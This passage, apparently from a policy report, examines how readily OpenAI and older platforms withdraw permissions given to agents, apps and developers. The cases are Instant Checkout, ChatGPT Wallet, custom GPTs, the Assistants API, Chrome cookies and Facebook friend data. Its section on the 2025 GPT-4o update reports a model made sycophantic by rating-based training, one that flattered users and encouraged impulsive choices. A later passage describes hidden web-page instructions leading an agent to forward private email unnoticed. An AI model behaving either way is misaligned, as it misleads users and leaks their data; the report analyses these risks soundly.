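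The withdrawal hurt several parties, though none very heavily as far as anyone has disclosed. Retailers that wanted to keep selling inside ChatGPT now had to design and maintain an app, which Shopifreaks described as shifting the development burden onto them. Merchants that had joined Instant Checkout also lost a small advantage, because OpenAI had counted it as one factor when ranking shops that sold the same product. PayPal lost an obvious place for people to use its wallet.

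OpenAI gave up its fee on each sale. Retail Systems said this could be a meaningful loss, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and it was unclear whether OpenAI would earn anything from purchases in apps. But at the volumes Etsy and Walmart described, the fees OpenAI was collecting must have been small, so it was mostly giving up money it had hoped to make later.

### What survived

The Agentic Commerce Protocol remained in use after OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, the feature it had created the protocol for. In its March post, OpenAI said it was extending the protocol to product search, and named Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Best Buy and three other large retailers that had already connected their catalogues. By April, Meta had also become a sponsor. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes the standard as jointly created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, and still includes checkout and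 payment among its functions.

This saved some of the merchants' work, though not all of it.

| What the merchant had built | Its use after March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Product feed | ChatGPT still uses it to show products, prices and stock |
| Checkout endpoints | Idle in ChatGPT for most merchants, but usable by other agents that follow the protocol |
| Handling of payment tokens | The same |
| Automatic order updates | Nothing to report to ChatGPT unless it placed the order |
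| The shop's ordinary website checkout | Takes the payment again |

The middle rows depend on other AI companies adopting the protocol. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers* is a guide to receiving orders from agents in general, so a merchant could in principle connect its existing endpoints to another assistant with modest changes. If no other assistant sends orders this way, the code is of little use. A merchant can leave it running, but somebody has to keep it secure and up to date.

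OpenAI may not have closed Instant Checkout to everyone. The documentation that TechInformed examined after the March announcement still offered the feature to approved partners, as did the May version of OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, which included an application form. By August, OpenAI had removed this offer from the specification but still published the technical instructions. Companies often leave old documentation online, so this is weak evidence that anyone was still selling through the feature, but it does mean that OpenAI kept most of what it would need to reopen Instant Checkout.

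### A withdrawal that few people resisted

The case does support the second premise to some extent. OpenAI had announced Instant Checkout as the start of a new era of shopping, with well-known partners and a new source of income. It still removed the feature within six months, before publishing an explanation. This speed suggests that the company was willing to disappoint its partners and admit that a prominent launch had failed.

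But withdrawing Instant Checkout took little resolve, because OpenAI's largest partners were hardly disappointed. Walmart had found that its own website sold more, and Etsy expected to carry on much as before. A DoorDash spokesperson told Modern Retail that the decision suited the company's goals.

Suppose instead that Instant Checkout had succeeded, and that two years later a tenth of Walmart's online orders came through it. Walmart might have reorganised its warehouses around those orders, and thousands of small Etsy sellers might have relied on them to pay their rent. If OpenAI then discovered that criminals could redirect some of the payments, it would have to choose between leaving a dangerous feature on and cutting off many people's income. The events of March 2026 give little indication of which it would choose.

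This problem extends beyond Instant Checkout. Companies often close products because few people use them, and those closures cause the least trouble. Counting past withdrawals would therefore make permissions look easier to reverse than they are. The harder cases are permissions that are both popular and harmful, and providers have a strong commercial reason to keep them.

Merchants do seem to be coming to depend on ChatGPT as a source of customers. Visits to retail sites from AI tools rose 693% year over year during the 2025 holiday season, according to Adobe figures cited by TechInformed. Shopify's catalogue and the large retailers' feeds now supply ChatGPT's product search. If scammers planted fake shops in the results and OpenAI had to suspend the search for a month, far more merchants would notice than noticed the end of Instant Checkout. Forrester advised merchants not to rely entirely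 on any one digital channel, and to keep their investment in new channels small until those channels prove their worth.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, just over eight months after removing Instant Checkout. Chaya Nayak, who leads its payments products, told CNBC that Wallet was "the next step" after product search, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). This time the agent pays on the shop's own website, as a customer would, using a card token once the user has passed a security check.

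OpenAI released Wallet more cautiously than Instant Checkout, which had been open to free users in the US from its first day. Wallet began with Pro subscribers in the US, and only through dots, because the company wanted to learn from a small group first. OpenAI also describes Wallet as a way for agents in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool, to make payments, so it probably intends to extend Wallet to them.

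Wallet accepts only US-issued credit cards, not debit or virtual cards, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum that summarizes OpenAI's help pages. Requiring credit cards gives users some protection if an agent buys the wrong thing, because the money does not leave their bank account immediately. The merchant remains the seller and handles cancellations and refunds, while the card issuer handles disputes.

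Each approval also records what the user allowed the agent to buy, which would be useful in a withdrawal. If OpenAI found that a fault had caused agents to order the wrong size of shoe for a week, it could compare the records with the orders and tell the affected customers, instead of asking everyone to check their statements.

OpenAI expects to let users delegate purchases within a standing budget eventually, but it has not done so yet. The security check therefore still limits a faulty agent to purchases that a person has looked at, however briefly.

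### Dependence without integration

Merchants do not need to build anything specifically for Wallet, because it uses the shop's normal payment page. The five checkout endpoints, the tests and the special payment tokens are no longer required. Even so, Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, expects merchants to do most of the adjusting. A retailer that has spent years blocking automated buyers from its checkout must now admit some of them and keep blocking the rest.

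According to OpenAI's playbook for businesses, the shop sets its firewall to recognise the signature on requests from OpenAI's agents and checks that its fraud software can read the user information sent with each request. This is much less work than an Instant Checkout integration, and less of it would be wasted if OpenAI closed Wallet. The shop would have a few unused settings, and its checkout would work as well as before for human customers.

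Some of the work has moved to companies that operate between shoppers and merchants. Besides the card networks, which issue the tokens, OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention firms (Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd) and three payment companies (Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe) so that their systems can distinguish agents' purchases from fraud. Each firm serves many merchants, so an improvement to one firm's system could make agent purchases work better at many shops at once.

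These intermediaries are likely to be less vulnerable to a withdrawal than a small merchant, because they can use much of the same technology for other companies' agents. American Express, for example, described Wallet as the first integration of its own programme for agent payments, and expects to bring such purchases to more of its cardholders. If OpenAI withdrew Wallet, American Express would lose some transactions but keep the programme. A card network also has far more influence over OpenAI than a single Etsy seller does, and would probably expect some warning.

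Merchants risk coming to depend on Wallet without noticing. Instant Checkout spread very slowly because merchants had to build it and OpenAI had to approve them, whereas Wallet can work at any shop that does not block it. Suppose a small pottery business sells 200 mugs a month. After a year, agents are making 60 of those sales each month, and the owner has hired a part-time packer to keep up. The owner has written no code for OpenAI and may not know where the extra orders come from. If Wallet closed and half of the agents' customers did not order for themselves, the shop would lose 30 sales a month and might have to let the packer go.

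OpenAI would also find it harder to warn such a business. It knew which merchants had joined Instant Checkout because it had approved them. With Wallet, it would have to work out from purchase records which shops relied on its agents, then find a contact at each one. A notice to card networks and payment companies would reach merchants faster, if those companies passed it on.

Users' dependence will probably grow most if OpenAI introduces standing budgets. Today, a shopper who loses Wallet can type in a card number and finish the order, because the shopper has already seen the basket. A family that has left its weekly groceries to an agent for a year might not know which shop the agent used or what it usually bought, and might learn of the withdrawal only when the food doesn't arrive. OpenAI could reduce this risk by sending users a list of their regular orders before it switches anything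 off.

OpenAI's incentives may also change. Constantin reported that OpenAI is not taking a share of Wallet purchases for now, so switching the feature off would cost it little direct income. If it later charges a commission, as it did with Instant Checkout, it will lose more income from a withdrawal as purchases grow.

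## Developers: notice periods, migration costs and abandoned withdrawals

A provider might keep a permission open to avoid losing commission, or because other businesses have put work into using it. Instant Checkout hardly tested that second reason, because so few companies had written code for it. OpenAI's developer products are a better test. The company said in January 2024 that people had made more than 3 million custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, reference files and, in some cases, connections to outside services. It plans to start switching them off on 11 December 2026.

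### What a withdrawal costs the provider

An integrator's switching cost is everything it spends or loses in moving to a replacement or managing without one. This includes programmers' time, staff training and any sales it misses in the meantime. Most of this cost never reaches the provider, but some does, for example when the provider compensates a large customer, or when developers who had to rewrite their software decline to build on its next product.

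A provider that considered only its own interests would withdraw a permission when

*bH* > *R* + *fC*

Here *H* is the harm that withdrawal would prevent, and *b* is the share of it that the provider would have borne through refunds, fines or lost users. *R* is the revenue the provider gives up. *C* is the integrators' total switching cost, and *f* is the share of it that the provider bears.

In this invented example, each integrator accounts for $10,000 of preventable harm over the permission's remaining life, $1,000 of the provider's revenue and $5,000 of switching costs. The provider bears a fifth of the switching costs.

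| | 30 integrators | A million integrators | A million, with most harm falling on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (*H*) | $300,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Provider's share of the harm (*b*) | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Harm the provider avoids (*bH*) | $150,000 | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Lost revenue (*R*) | $30,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Switching costs that fall back (*fC*) | $30,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
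| Provider's decision | Withdraw | Withdraw | Keep |

If 30 businesses have integrated, roughly the number of Shopify merchants that Instant Checkout reached, withdrawing the permission avoids $150,000 of harm at a cost of $60,000. With a million, it avoids about $5 billion of harm at a cost of about $2 billion, so withdrawal is still worthwhile. Each business that adopts a permission usually adds to both the harm and the cost of withdrawing it, so growth alone doesn't lock the provider into keeping it.

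In the last column, the provider keeps the permission because it bears only a tenth of the harm. Suppose agents buy up concert tickets within seconds of their release. The users who sent them are delighted, and the fans who miss out have never dealt with the provider and may not know whom to blame. Withdrawing the permission would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost the provider and integrators a combined $6 billion, but the provider itself would lose more than it gained. On these figures, it withdraws the permission only if it bears more than 20% of the harm.

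Lock-in can also come from the integrators' influence over the provider. A million integrators may include a few whose departure would badly hurt the provider, or may have a trade association that can organise a boycott. If the provider bore more than 80% of the switching costs, it would keep the permission even if it also bore half of the harm.

Permissions may also become harder to withdraw over time, as Collingridge warned. If switching now cost each integrator $25,000, the provider would again keep the permission. But this time withdrawal would cost the integrators more than the harm it prevented, so everyone would be better off if the provider could repair or narrow the permission instead.

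### Notice and exposure

A provider can reduce switching costs by giving notice. A developer with a year to prepare can test the replacement properly, fit the work around other projects and warn customers. But if the provider is withdrawing the permission because it is dangerous, people remain exposed to the danger during the notice period.

In another invented example, switching costs an integrator $5,000 with no notice, $3,000 with three months' notice and $1,500 with a year's. The table adds the harm that occurs before the permission ends.

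| Notice | Total cost if the flaw does $1,000 of harm a month | Total cost if it does $100 of harm a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Three months | $6,000 | $3,300 |
| A year | $13,500 | $2,700 |

Immediate withdrawal is best for the serious flaw and a year's notice for the minor one. The table assumes that harm continues at the same rate until the notice period ends. The rate might fall as integrators leave early, or rise if criminals learn from the announcement that there is a flaw and how long they have to exploit it.

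OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get only two weeks. It can move faster if safety or compliance requires it. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its cloud service, can also retire models in an emergency for security or compliance reasons. These exceptions are useful because developers who read them know not to count on the full period. However, the promised periods apply to models, and OpenAI gave subscribers no public notice when it closed ChatGPT agent.

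OpenAI can also shorten notice periods. In August 2026, its *Deprecations* page set a three-month minimum for specialised variants only. By November, it had added image generation models to that category and given users of one, gpt-image-2, three months' notice, compared with six for users of the previous version. In October, OpenAI announced that it would remove two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from the API after three months. Its schedule gives no safety or compliance reason for allowing them half the usual minimum.

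Providers sometimes postpone a shutdown. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email that a user reposted on the company's developer forum, listed a version of the speech model gpt-4o-mini-tts for shutdown on 23 July 2026. OpenAI's later schedule lists the same version for 6 January 2027. A developer who hurried to meet the July deadline could have waited another five months.

A provider can reduce the conflict between notice and safety by closing a permission to newcomers first. OpenAI is doing this with fine-tuning, which lets developers train their own versions of its models. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never used fine-tuning from starting. In July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and in January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from training new versions. Their existing versions will work until OpenAI retires the underlying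 models. This order affects the developers with the least to lose first and prevents new integrations during the eight months of notice.

The same approach could work for a dangerous agent permission. A provider might stop accepting new merchants and cap each purchase at $50 immediately, then give existing merchants three months before ending payments. This would leave some people exposed, but far fewer than if new merchants could keep joining until the last day.

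### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 so that other companies could connect their services to the chatbot. Zapier, which links thousands of business apps, built one that let ChatGPT take actions in those apps. These plugins are separate from the ones OpenAI offers today.

Users could not start new chats with plugins after 19 March 2024 or continue existing ones after 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, mentions the GPT Store, which opened on 10 January, so developers had at most ten weeks' notice before the first cutoff. Zapier published its own notice to explain the dates to its users.

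OpenAI said that custom GPTs, which replaced plugins, had all the same features. Some developers disagreed, and Gizmodo quoted one who considered plugins superior. Users could turn on up to three plugins in the same chat, whereas each GPT came with a fixed set of tools. But developers could reuse much of their work, because a GPT's connection to an outside service, called an action, used the same kind of technical description as a plugin. There were only a little over 1,000 plugins, so the total work of switching was probably small.

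### The Assistants API

The Assistants API, released in November 2023, gave developers a ready-made way to build assistants. OpenAI stored each conversation, shortened it when it grew too long and managed the assistant's use of tools.

In March 2025, OpenAI told developers that it intended to close the Assistants API in the first half of 2026, once the newer Responses API could do everything the old one did. A user quoted the statement in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*. That August, OpenAI set the closure for 26 August 2026, in an email that a customer of the software company Zoho reposted as *Deprecation Notice*. It kept to that date, so developers had a full year after the formal notice and about 17 months after the first warning.

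Moving between the two APIs took work, although the email described them as equal in features. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* explains that the developer's software now has to trim long conversations, retry failed requests and manage the exchange with tools. A business could previously create assistants automatically, perhaps one for each customer. The guide recommends replacing them with saved "prompts", which a person has to create in OpenAI's dashboard.

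In June 2026, before the Assistants API had closed, OpenAI announced that it would retire those prompts as well, with 30 November as their last day. A developer who followed the guide and moved to prompts on the Assistants API's final day would have had 96 days before needing to move the instructions again, this time into the application's own code.

OpenAI had promised that developers could preserve all their data. The guide includes code for copying old conversations, but the code no longer works because the API it relies on has been shut down. Developers who neither copied the conversations in time nor kept their own records can't retrieve them.

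A year's notice to developers may become much less by the time it reaches their customers. OpenWidget, which provides chat tools for websites, told customers in *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), last updated a week before the shutdown, that it would not support OpenAI's replacement. It decided that the feature was not worth the switching cost and switched off its assistant a day before OpenAI's deadline, and customers lost access to the chat history.

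### Sync connectors

OpenAI reported on 16 October 2026 that it had retired administrator-managed sync connectors, which copied and indexed a company's documents for ChatGPT to search later. It told customers to use its apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams instead, which look up documents when someone asks a question. OpenAI had not announced the retirement date in the previous five weeks of release notes, though it may have warned administrators directly.

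Companies lost the prebuilt index, which may matter for searches across very large collections. Where the new content controls are available, administrators gained more say over what ChatGPT can read in some of these services. The live connection that replaced the index is also better if access is later withdrawn, because it should leave less behind than an index, which someone would also have to delete.

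### Custom GPTs

The retirement of custom GPTs affects far more people than the other three closures. On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire them on every ChatGPT plan and move their creators to the new type of plugin. The standard retirement date is 11 December, which gives 91 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, a US government security programme, have until 11 February 2027. Blanco (2026) reported in *Retiro de GPT personalizados* that the December date still stood on 2 December.

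For most GPTs the move should be easy, because OpenAI's migration tool copies instructions, reference files and connected apps. Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) notes that the tool does not copy custom actions, model choice, past conversations or sharing settings. A charity that built a GPT to answer members' questions would therefore have to share the new plugin with its members. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT may not have access to its replacement.

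Custom actions are the closest example here of an agent permission, since they let a GPT act in another company's system, such as by filing a support ticket. To restore that ability, a developer has to build a Model Context Protocol server. A travel company that connected its booking system to ChatGPT as a plugin in 2023 and rewrote the connection as a GPT action in 2024 would now need to build it a third time to give ChatGPT much the same permission as before.

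OpenAI also changed its planned replacement for GPTs. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) told business customers that GPTs would remain available for the time being and would soon be easy to convert into workspace agents, which teams can share. Less than five months later, the retirement announcement directed users to plugins instead. Anyone who had started planning for workspace agents had reason to be more cautious about the next migration plan.

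Digital Matters found that OpenAI also postponed the date it planned to stop the creation of new GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces, from 25 September to 26 October. People can no longer create GPTs on personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*.

### What the closures have in common

| What OpenAI closed | Notice | Replacement | What developers or users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
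| ChatGPT plugins, March to April 2024 | At most ten weeks | Custom GPTs | Free choice of several plugins in one chat |
| Assistants API, 26 August 2026 | A year | Responses API | Conversations not copied in time, and some automatic management |
| Sync connectors, by 16 October 2026 | No date in the previous five weeks of release notes | Apps that search in real time | The index prepared in advance |
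| Custom GPTs, planned for 11 December 2026 | 91 days | New plugins | Custom actions until rebuilt, model choice, past conversations and sharing settings |

OpenAI is willing to make developers do extra work. This supports the second premise more strongly than Instant Checkout did, because many of the people affected wanted to keep what they had. OpenAI also made extra work for developers who build agents when it closed Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents that it had launched in October 2025, after about six months' notice.

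But every product in the table had a replacement, so OpenAI could expect to keep most of the customers and their revenue. It also saved the cost of maintaining two systems, a saving the inequality leaves out. Closing a product under these conditions can make sense even if it prevents no harm.

A withdrawal for safety may not have these advantages. If criminals can manipulate any agent with permission to pay, OpenAI cannot solve the problem by offering merchants another way for agents to pay. OpenAI would lose the revenue until it found a fix, and developers would have nowhere to move their integrations.

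### The return of GPT-4o

Users persuaded OpenAI to reverse a withdrawal in August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's main model, from most users' menus. Some people complained that their usual ways of working no longer gave good results, and others missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later promised plenty of notice before any further removal.

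The episode indicates how OpenAI responds when enough paying customers object, although it was not the withdrawal of a permission, since replacing a model does not necessarily change what an agent may do. Restoring GPT-4o was also easy because OpenAI was still running it for developers. The following summer, subscribers who complained about losing signed-in browsing waited almost seven weeks, but there were far fewer of them and OpenAI had already replaced the old product.

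OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept it inside their custom GPTs until 3 April. The August complaints had delayed the withdrawal by about six months, during which most users moved to newer models on their own.

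Waiting for demand to fall before withdrawing a product is sensible when the product is merely old, but it works badly if popularity is part of the problem. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was a warning sign, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. On that view, the most attached users had the most to gain from the withdrawal and were also the most likely to oppose it.

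OpenAI abandoned a smaller cut in October 2026. It had emailed subscribers to its $200 Pro plan on 29 September to announce a lower allowance for ChatGPT Work and Codex. A month later, it cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowance of those already on the lower limit, without explaining why. Customers who hear of such reversals may reasonably complain about the next cut before adapting to it.

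### Third-party cookies in Chrome

No provider has yet permanently withdrawn an agent permission that many businesses relied on. Older platforms have tried to withdraw comparable permissions, with mixed results.

A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the one whose website a person is visiting. An advertising firm with cookies on thousands of sites can recognise the same browser on all of them and use what the person reads or buys to choose advertisements. In January 2020, Google announced that it would end its Chrome browser's support for these cookies within two years.

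Google postponed the removal to 2023, then 2024, then 2025. In January 2024 it turned the cookies off for 1% of Chrome users, about 30 million people, as a test. That July it dropped the plan and proposed to let users choose. In April 2025 it dropped the new choice screen too, leaving people with the existing privacy settings.

Websites and advertisers would have faced heavy switching costs. In a 2019 Google experiment, large publishers earned 52% less advertising revenue on average from visitors whose third-party cookies were disabled. Google also earned money from advertising on other companies' sites. Much of the harm fell on people who could be tracked by strangers as they browsed, and few of them would have left Chrome because of it. In the inequality, *R* and *fC* were high and *b* was low.

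Integrators' costs alone don't explain Google's failure to remove the cookies. Britain's competition regulator feared that removing them would strengthen Google's advertising business at the expense of rivals. In 2022 Google gave the regulator legally binding commitments, including not to remove the cookies until those concerns were resolved.

Apple withdrew the same permission with much less delay. Its Safari browser began blocking all third-party cookies by default in March 2020. Advertisers and publishers had to adapt to this as well, but Apple did not depend on advertising across other companies' websites. The technical permission and the harm were much the same, so the difference in outcome probably has a lot to do with what each company stood to lose, and with Chrome's larger share of users.

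Google's decision to keep third-party cookies in Chrome hurt businesses that had prepared for their removal. Google had spent years developing replacement technologies called the Privacy Sandbox, and advertising companies had paid engineers to test them. Google retired most of these technologies in October 2025, which left companies that had prepared for the first deadline worse off than those that had ignored every deadline. After an experience like that, integrators have less reason to start migrating when a provider gives notice, which makes the next withdrawal more disruptive.

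### Friends' data on Facebook

Facebook did withdraw outside apps' access to information about users' friends. From 2010, a person who installed an outside company's app on Facebook could let it collect information such as their friends' interests and locations. The friends had not installed the app and often did not know about it. Facebook announced the withdrawal on 30 April 2014. New apps lost access immediately, and existing ones had a year to adapt.

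In the summer of 2014, during the year of notice, a personality-quiz app run by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, was still collecting friends' data under the old rules. Kogan passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people had installed the app, but Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million people might have been shared. When Facebook closed the permission in 2015, it could not recover the copies.

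If Facebook had withdrawn the permission from every app on the day of the announcement, it would have prevented much of that collection but broken thousands of ordinary apps, including games and dating services that used friends' data to connect people. Facebook could have reduced the danger with less disruption by limiting how many friends' profiles each app could read during the year.

Facebook also made exceptions to the closure. It told the US Congress in 2018 that it had given 61 companies extra time, usually up to six months. Dozens of device makers, including Apple and Samsung, had separate arrangements that gave some of them access to friends' data for years longer. A company with enough influence could keep a permission that Facebook had publicly ended, so the official closing date doesn't reliably show when outside companies lost access to people's data.

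### How far the comparison with agents holds

Agents can expose the data of people who never agreed to use them, as Facebook's apps did. If someone connects a mailbox to ChatGPT, the agent can read messages from friends, patients or clients who have no OpenAI account. If something went wrong, the provider would hear from its own users, but the people who wrote those messages might never find out. The provider therefore has too little reason to prevent this kind of harm.

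Large partners may also win exceptions. OpenAI already lets some Enterprise customers keep custom GPTs for two months longer than other users. An extension like this does little harm if the aim is to simplify a product range, but it would be much worse if the permission were dangerous and the customers with extensions used it most.

Purchases are less like the older cases because harm from payments will probably come to light sooner than harm from data collection, and more of it will probably fall on companies able to demand action. A person can go for years without knowing that an advertiser has tracked them, but an unwanted television appears on a card statement within days. When the customer complains, the merchant or card issuer may have to return the money, so both have an incentive to press the provider for a fix.

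Merchants also have more alternatives than publishers had when Chrome planned to remove third-party cookies, as long as several companies' agents compete. If most shoppers came to use one company's agent, merchants would have no comparable alternative, and withdrawing the agent's permissions would become more like the problem Google faced in removing cookies.

The provider's business model may matter as much as the technology. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases, so its position is closer to Apple's than to Google's, but that would change if it charged a commission.

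## Features paused because something went wrong

The third premise is that the provider notices problems in time and keeps the permission off until it has fixed them. This matters even if the provider has little to lose from withdrawing the permission. OpenAI's closures of plugins, custom GPTs and Instant Checkout do not test this premise, because OpenAI did not attribute any of them to harm.

Three cases from OpenAI are a better test. The company switched off web browsing in ChatGPT in 2023, reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and in July 2025 removed an option that let search engines list shared chats.

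| | Browsing | GPT-4o update | Search listing of shared chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | To a waiting list from 23 March 2023, to Plus subscribers from 12 May | 24–25 April 2025 | Date not announced |
| Who noticed the problem | Users and the head of Microsoft's Bing | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | Journalists |
| Switched off | 3 July 2023, 52 days after the wider release | From 28 April 2025, four days after release began | 31 July 2025 |
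| What users lost | Answers about recent events | The update's intended improvements | A way to publish useful chats |
| Return | 27 September 2023, after 86 days | The faulty version never returned | Had not returned by the end of October 2026 |

Only browsing resembles an agent permission, and it was narrow because ChatGPT could only fetch and read web pages. Operator introduced clicking and typing more than a year and a half later.

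### Browsing in 2023

Browsing used Microsoft's Bing search engine to find pages, so that ChatGPT could discuss events after September 2021, when its training data ended. But a subscriber who asked for the full text of an article sometimes got it, even if the publisher charged for it.

People began to complain publicly about a week before the pause, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled*. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* reported that the head of Bing joined in. He said that Microsoft's own chatbot could keep paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had marked the page, and that he would tell OpenAI to check. Microsoft, a partner of OpenAI, had therefore already built a safeguard that OpenAI's browsing feature either lacked or failed to apply.

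OpenAI had released browsing in two stages, and the first lasted 50 days without a pause. Either the people on the waiting list didn't ask for paywalled articles, or too few did for anyone to complain.

OpenAI switched the feature off for everyone within about a week of the complaints becoming public, saying it wanted to "do right by content owners". In a later post quoted by Digital Trends, it thanked subscribers for their feedback and said this was why it had started with a beta. That defence is fair, because only paying subscribers had the feature, no business had built anything on it, and people who needed recent information could use Microsoft's chatbot in the meantime. The publishers were not OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI was also acting on harm to outsiders, although large publishers can put much more pressure on a provider than most outsiders can.

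It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the fault before it restored browsing. OpenAI announced the return in its release notes and promised direct links to sources, but did not explain what had changed about paywalled articles. The three-month pause was long enough for a proper repair, but a minor feature might also wait about that long for somebody to have time to work on it. The pause could not affect articles that subscribers had already copied.

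### The GPT-4o update

When OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update, it changed the model's manner but not what agents were allowed to do.

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to training. A model learns to produce responses that score well, and OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to be agreed with, and OpenAI believes that the new score, combined with other changes, weakened the main score, which had kept flattery under control.

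Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI acted much faster after launch. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI did not want to destabilise the service, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

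A quick partial fix followed by full removal would also work for a dangerous agent permission. For example, a provider could cap purchases at $20 on Sunday night and block them entirely on Monday. But OpenAI had two advantages that it may not have with payments. The previous version still worked, and the update was only four days old, so nobody had had time to build on it.

OpenAI also changed its launch process. It said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy and might let volunteers try some updates first.

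The episode is a warning against using customers' approval as a sign of safety. People might rate an agent highly for asking fewer questions until a fraud happens that one of the omitted questions would have stopped. OpenAI relied on the same kind of evidence when it cut back permission prompts for health records.

### Shared chats in search results

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by link. At some point OpenAI added a checkbox that also let search engines list the conversation. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* says the option rolled out quietly. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT don't mention the option being added or removed, so nobody outside the company can say how long people were exposed.

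The magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations by searching Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). Willison (2025) noted that some were extremely private. The conversations did not directly identify users, but several contained details that could help a stranger identify them. In *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, Morris (2025) reported that OpenAI at first defended the checkbox's label as "sufficiently clear". However, the magazine's reporting suggested that people may have ticked the box because they thought they had to do so to send a chat to a friend.

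OpenAI then backed down on 31 July, when its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. He called the option a short-lived experiment.

Removing the checkbox prevented new mistakes but did not remove existing listings from search engines, which OpenAI does not run. The listings soon disappeared from Google, but PC Mag still found them in Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to its report reproduced in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*. OpenAI has since been more careful with public pages. The user profiles it introduced in September 2026 are private unless the user publishes them, and they never display conversations.

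OpenAI could have found this problem as easily as the journalists did, by searching Google for the web address of its shared chats. It had also received and rejected the complaint before changing its mind. So the company responded quickly to publicity, which is useful but much less than the third premise requires.

Anyone could see all three faults by reading the paywalled article, the flattery or the search result. Agents can fail much less visibly. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent forward a private email, the user may see only that the agent finished the task. OpenAI might then have no complaints to act on, and journalists could not find the failure with a search engine.

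### No safety pause of an agent permission

No public record has emerged of OpenAI pausing or narrowing a released agent permission and citing safety as the reason. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes from January 2025 to 30 October 2026 list no such pause of signed-in browsing, connected apps, purchases or dots. News searches covering 2025 and 2026 found pauses of training instead, and outage reports describe technical faults.

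This is decent evidence that OpenAI has not made a large, announced pause, but weaker evidence about small or quiet ones. The same release notes leave out the launches of ChatGPT agent and Atlas, as well as the 2026 gap in signed-in browsing, which OpenAI never explained. ChatGPT Wallet opened after the period the notes cover and had been running for only three weeks by early December.

A few events come close.

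In June 2026 OpenAI tightened access to Codex's remote control, which lets people direct a coding agent on their computer from a phone. Users now had to pair each phone with each computer by scanning a code. Connections used since 8 June kept working, but users had to set up the others again. The obvious purpose was security, but OpenAI did not report that anything had gone wrong, and it made the feature generally available in the same announcement.

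That month OpenAI also opened Lockdown Mode to everyone with a ChatGPT account. It restricts live browsing, deep research, agent mode and file downloads to make it harder for hidden instructions to extract private data. This is the clearest example of OpenAI limiting an agent on safety grounds, but the limits apply only to users who turn them on, such as a journalist with confidential sources. That makes sense if the risk is concentrated among people who know they are targets, but it does little for a pensioner who has never heard of prompt injection and has just connected a mailbox.

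SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* says some researchers reported losing access under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme in August 2026. If so, OpenAI did withdraw access from outsiders amid safety concerns. However, the account is second-hand, and the programme gives selected people access for security work, which is very different from a permission that shops or ordinary users rely on.

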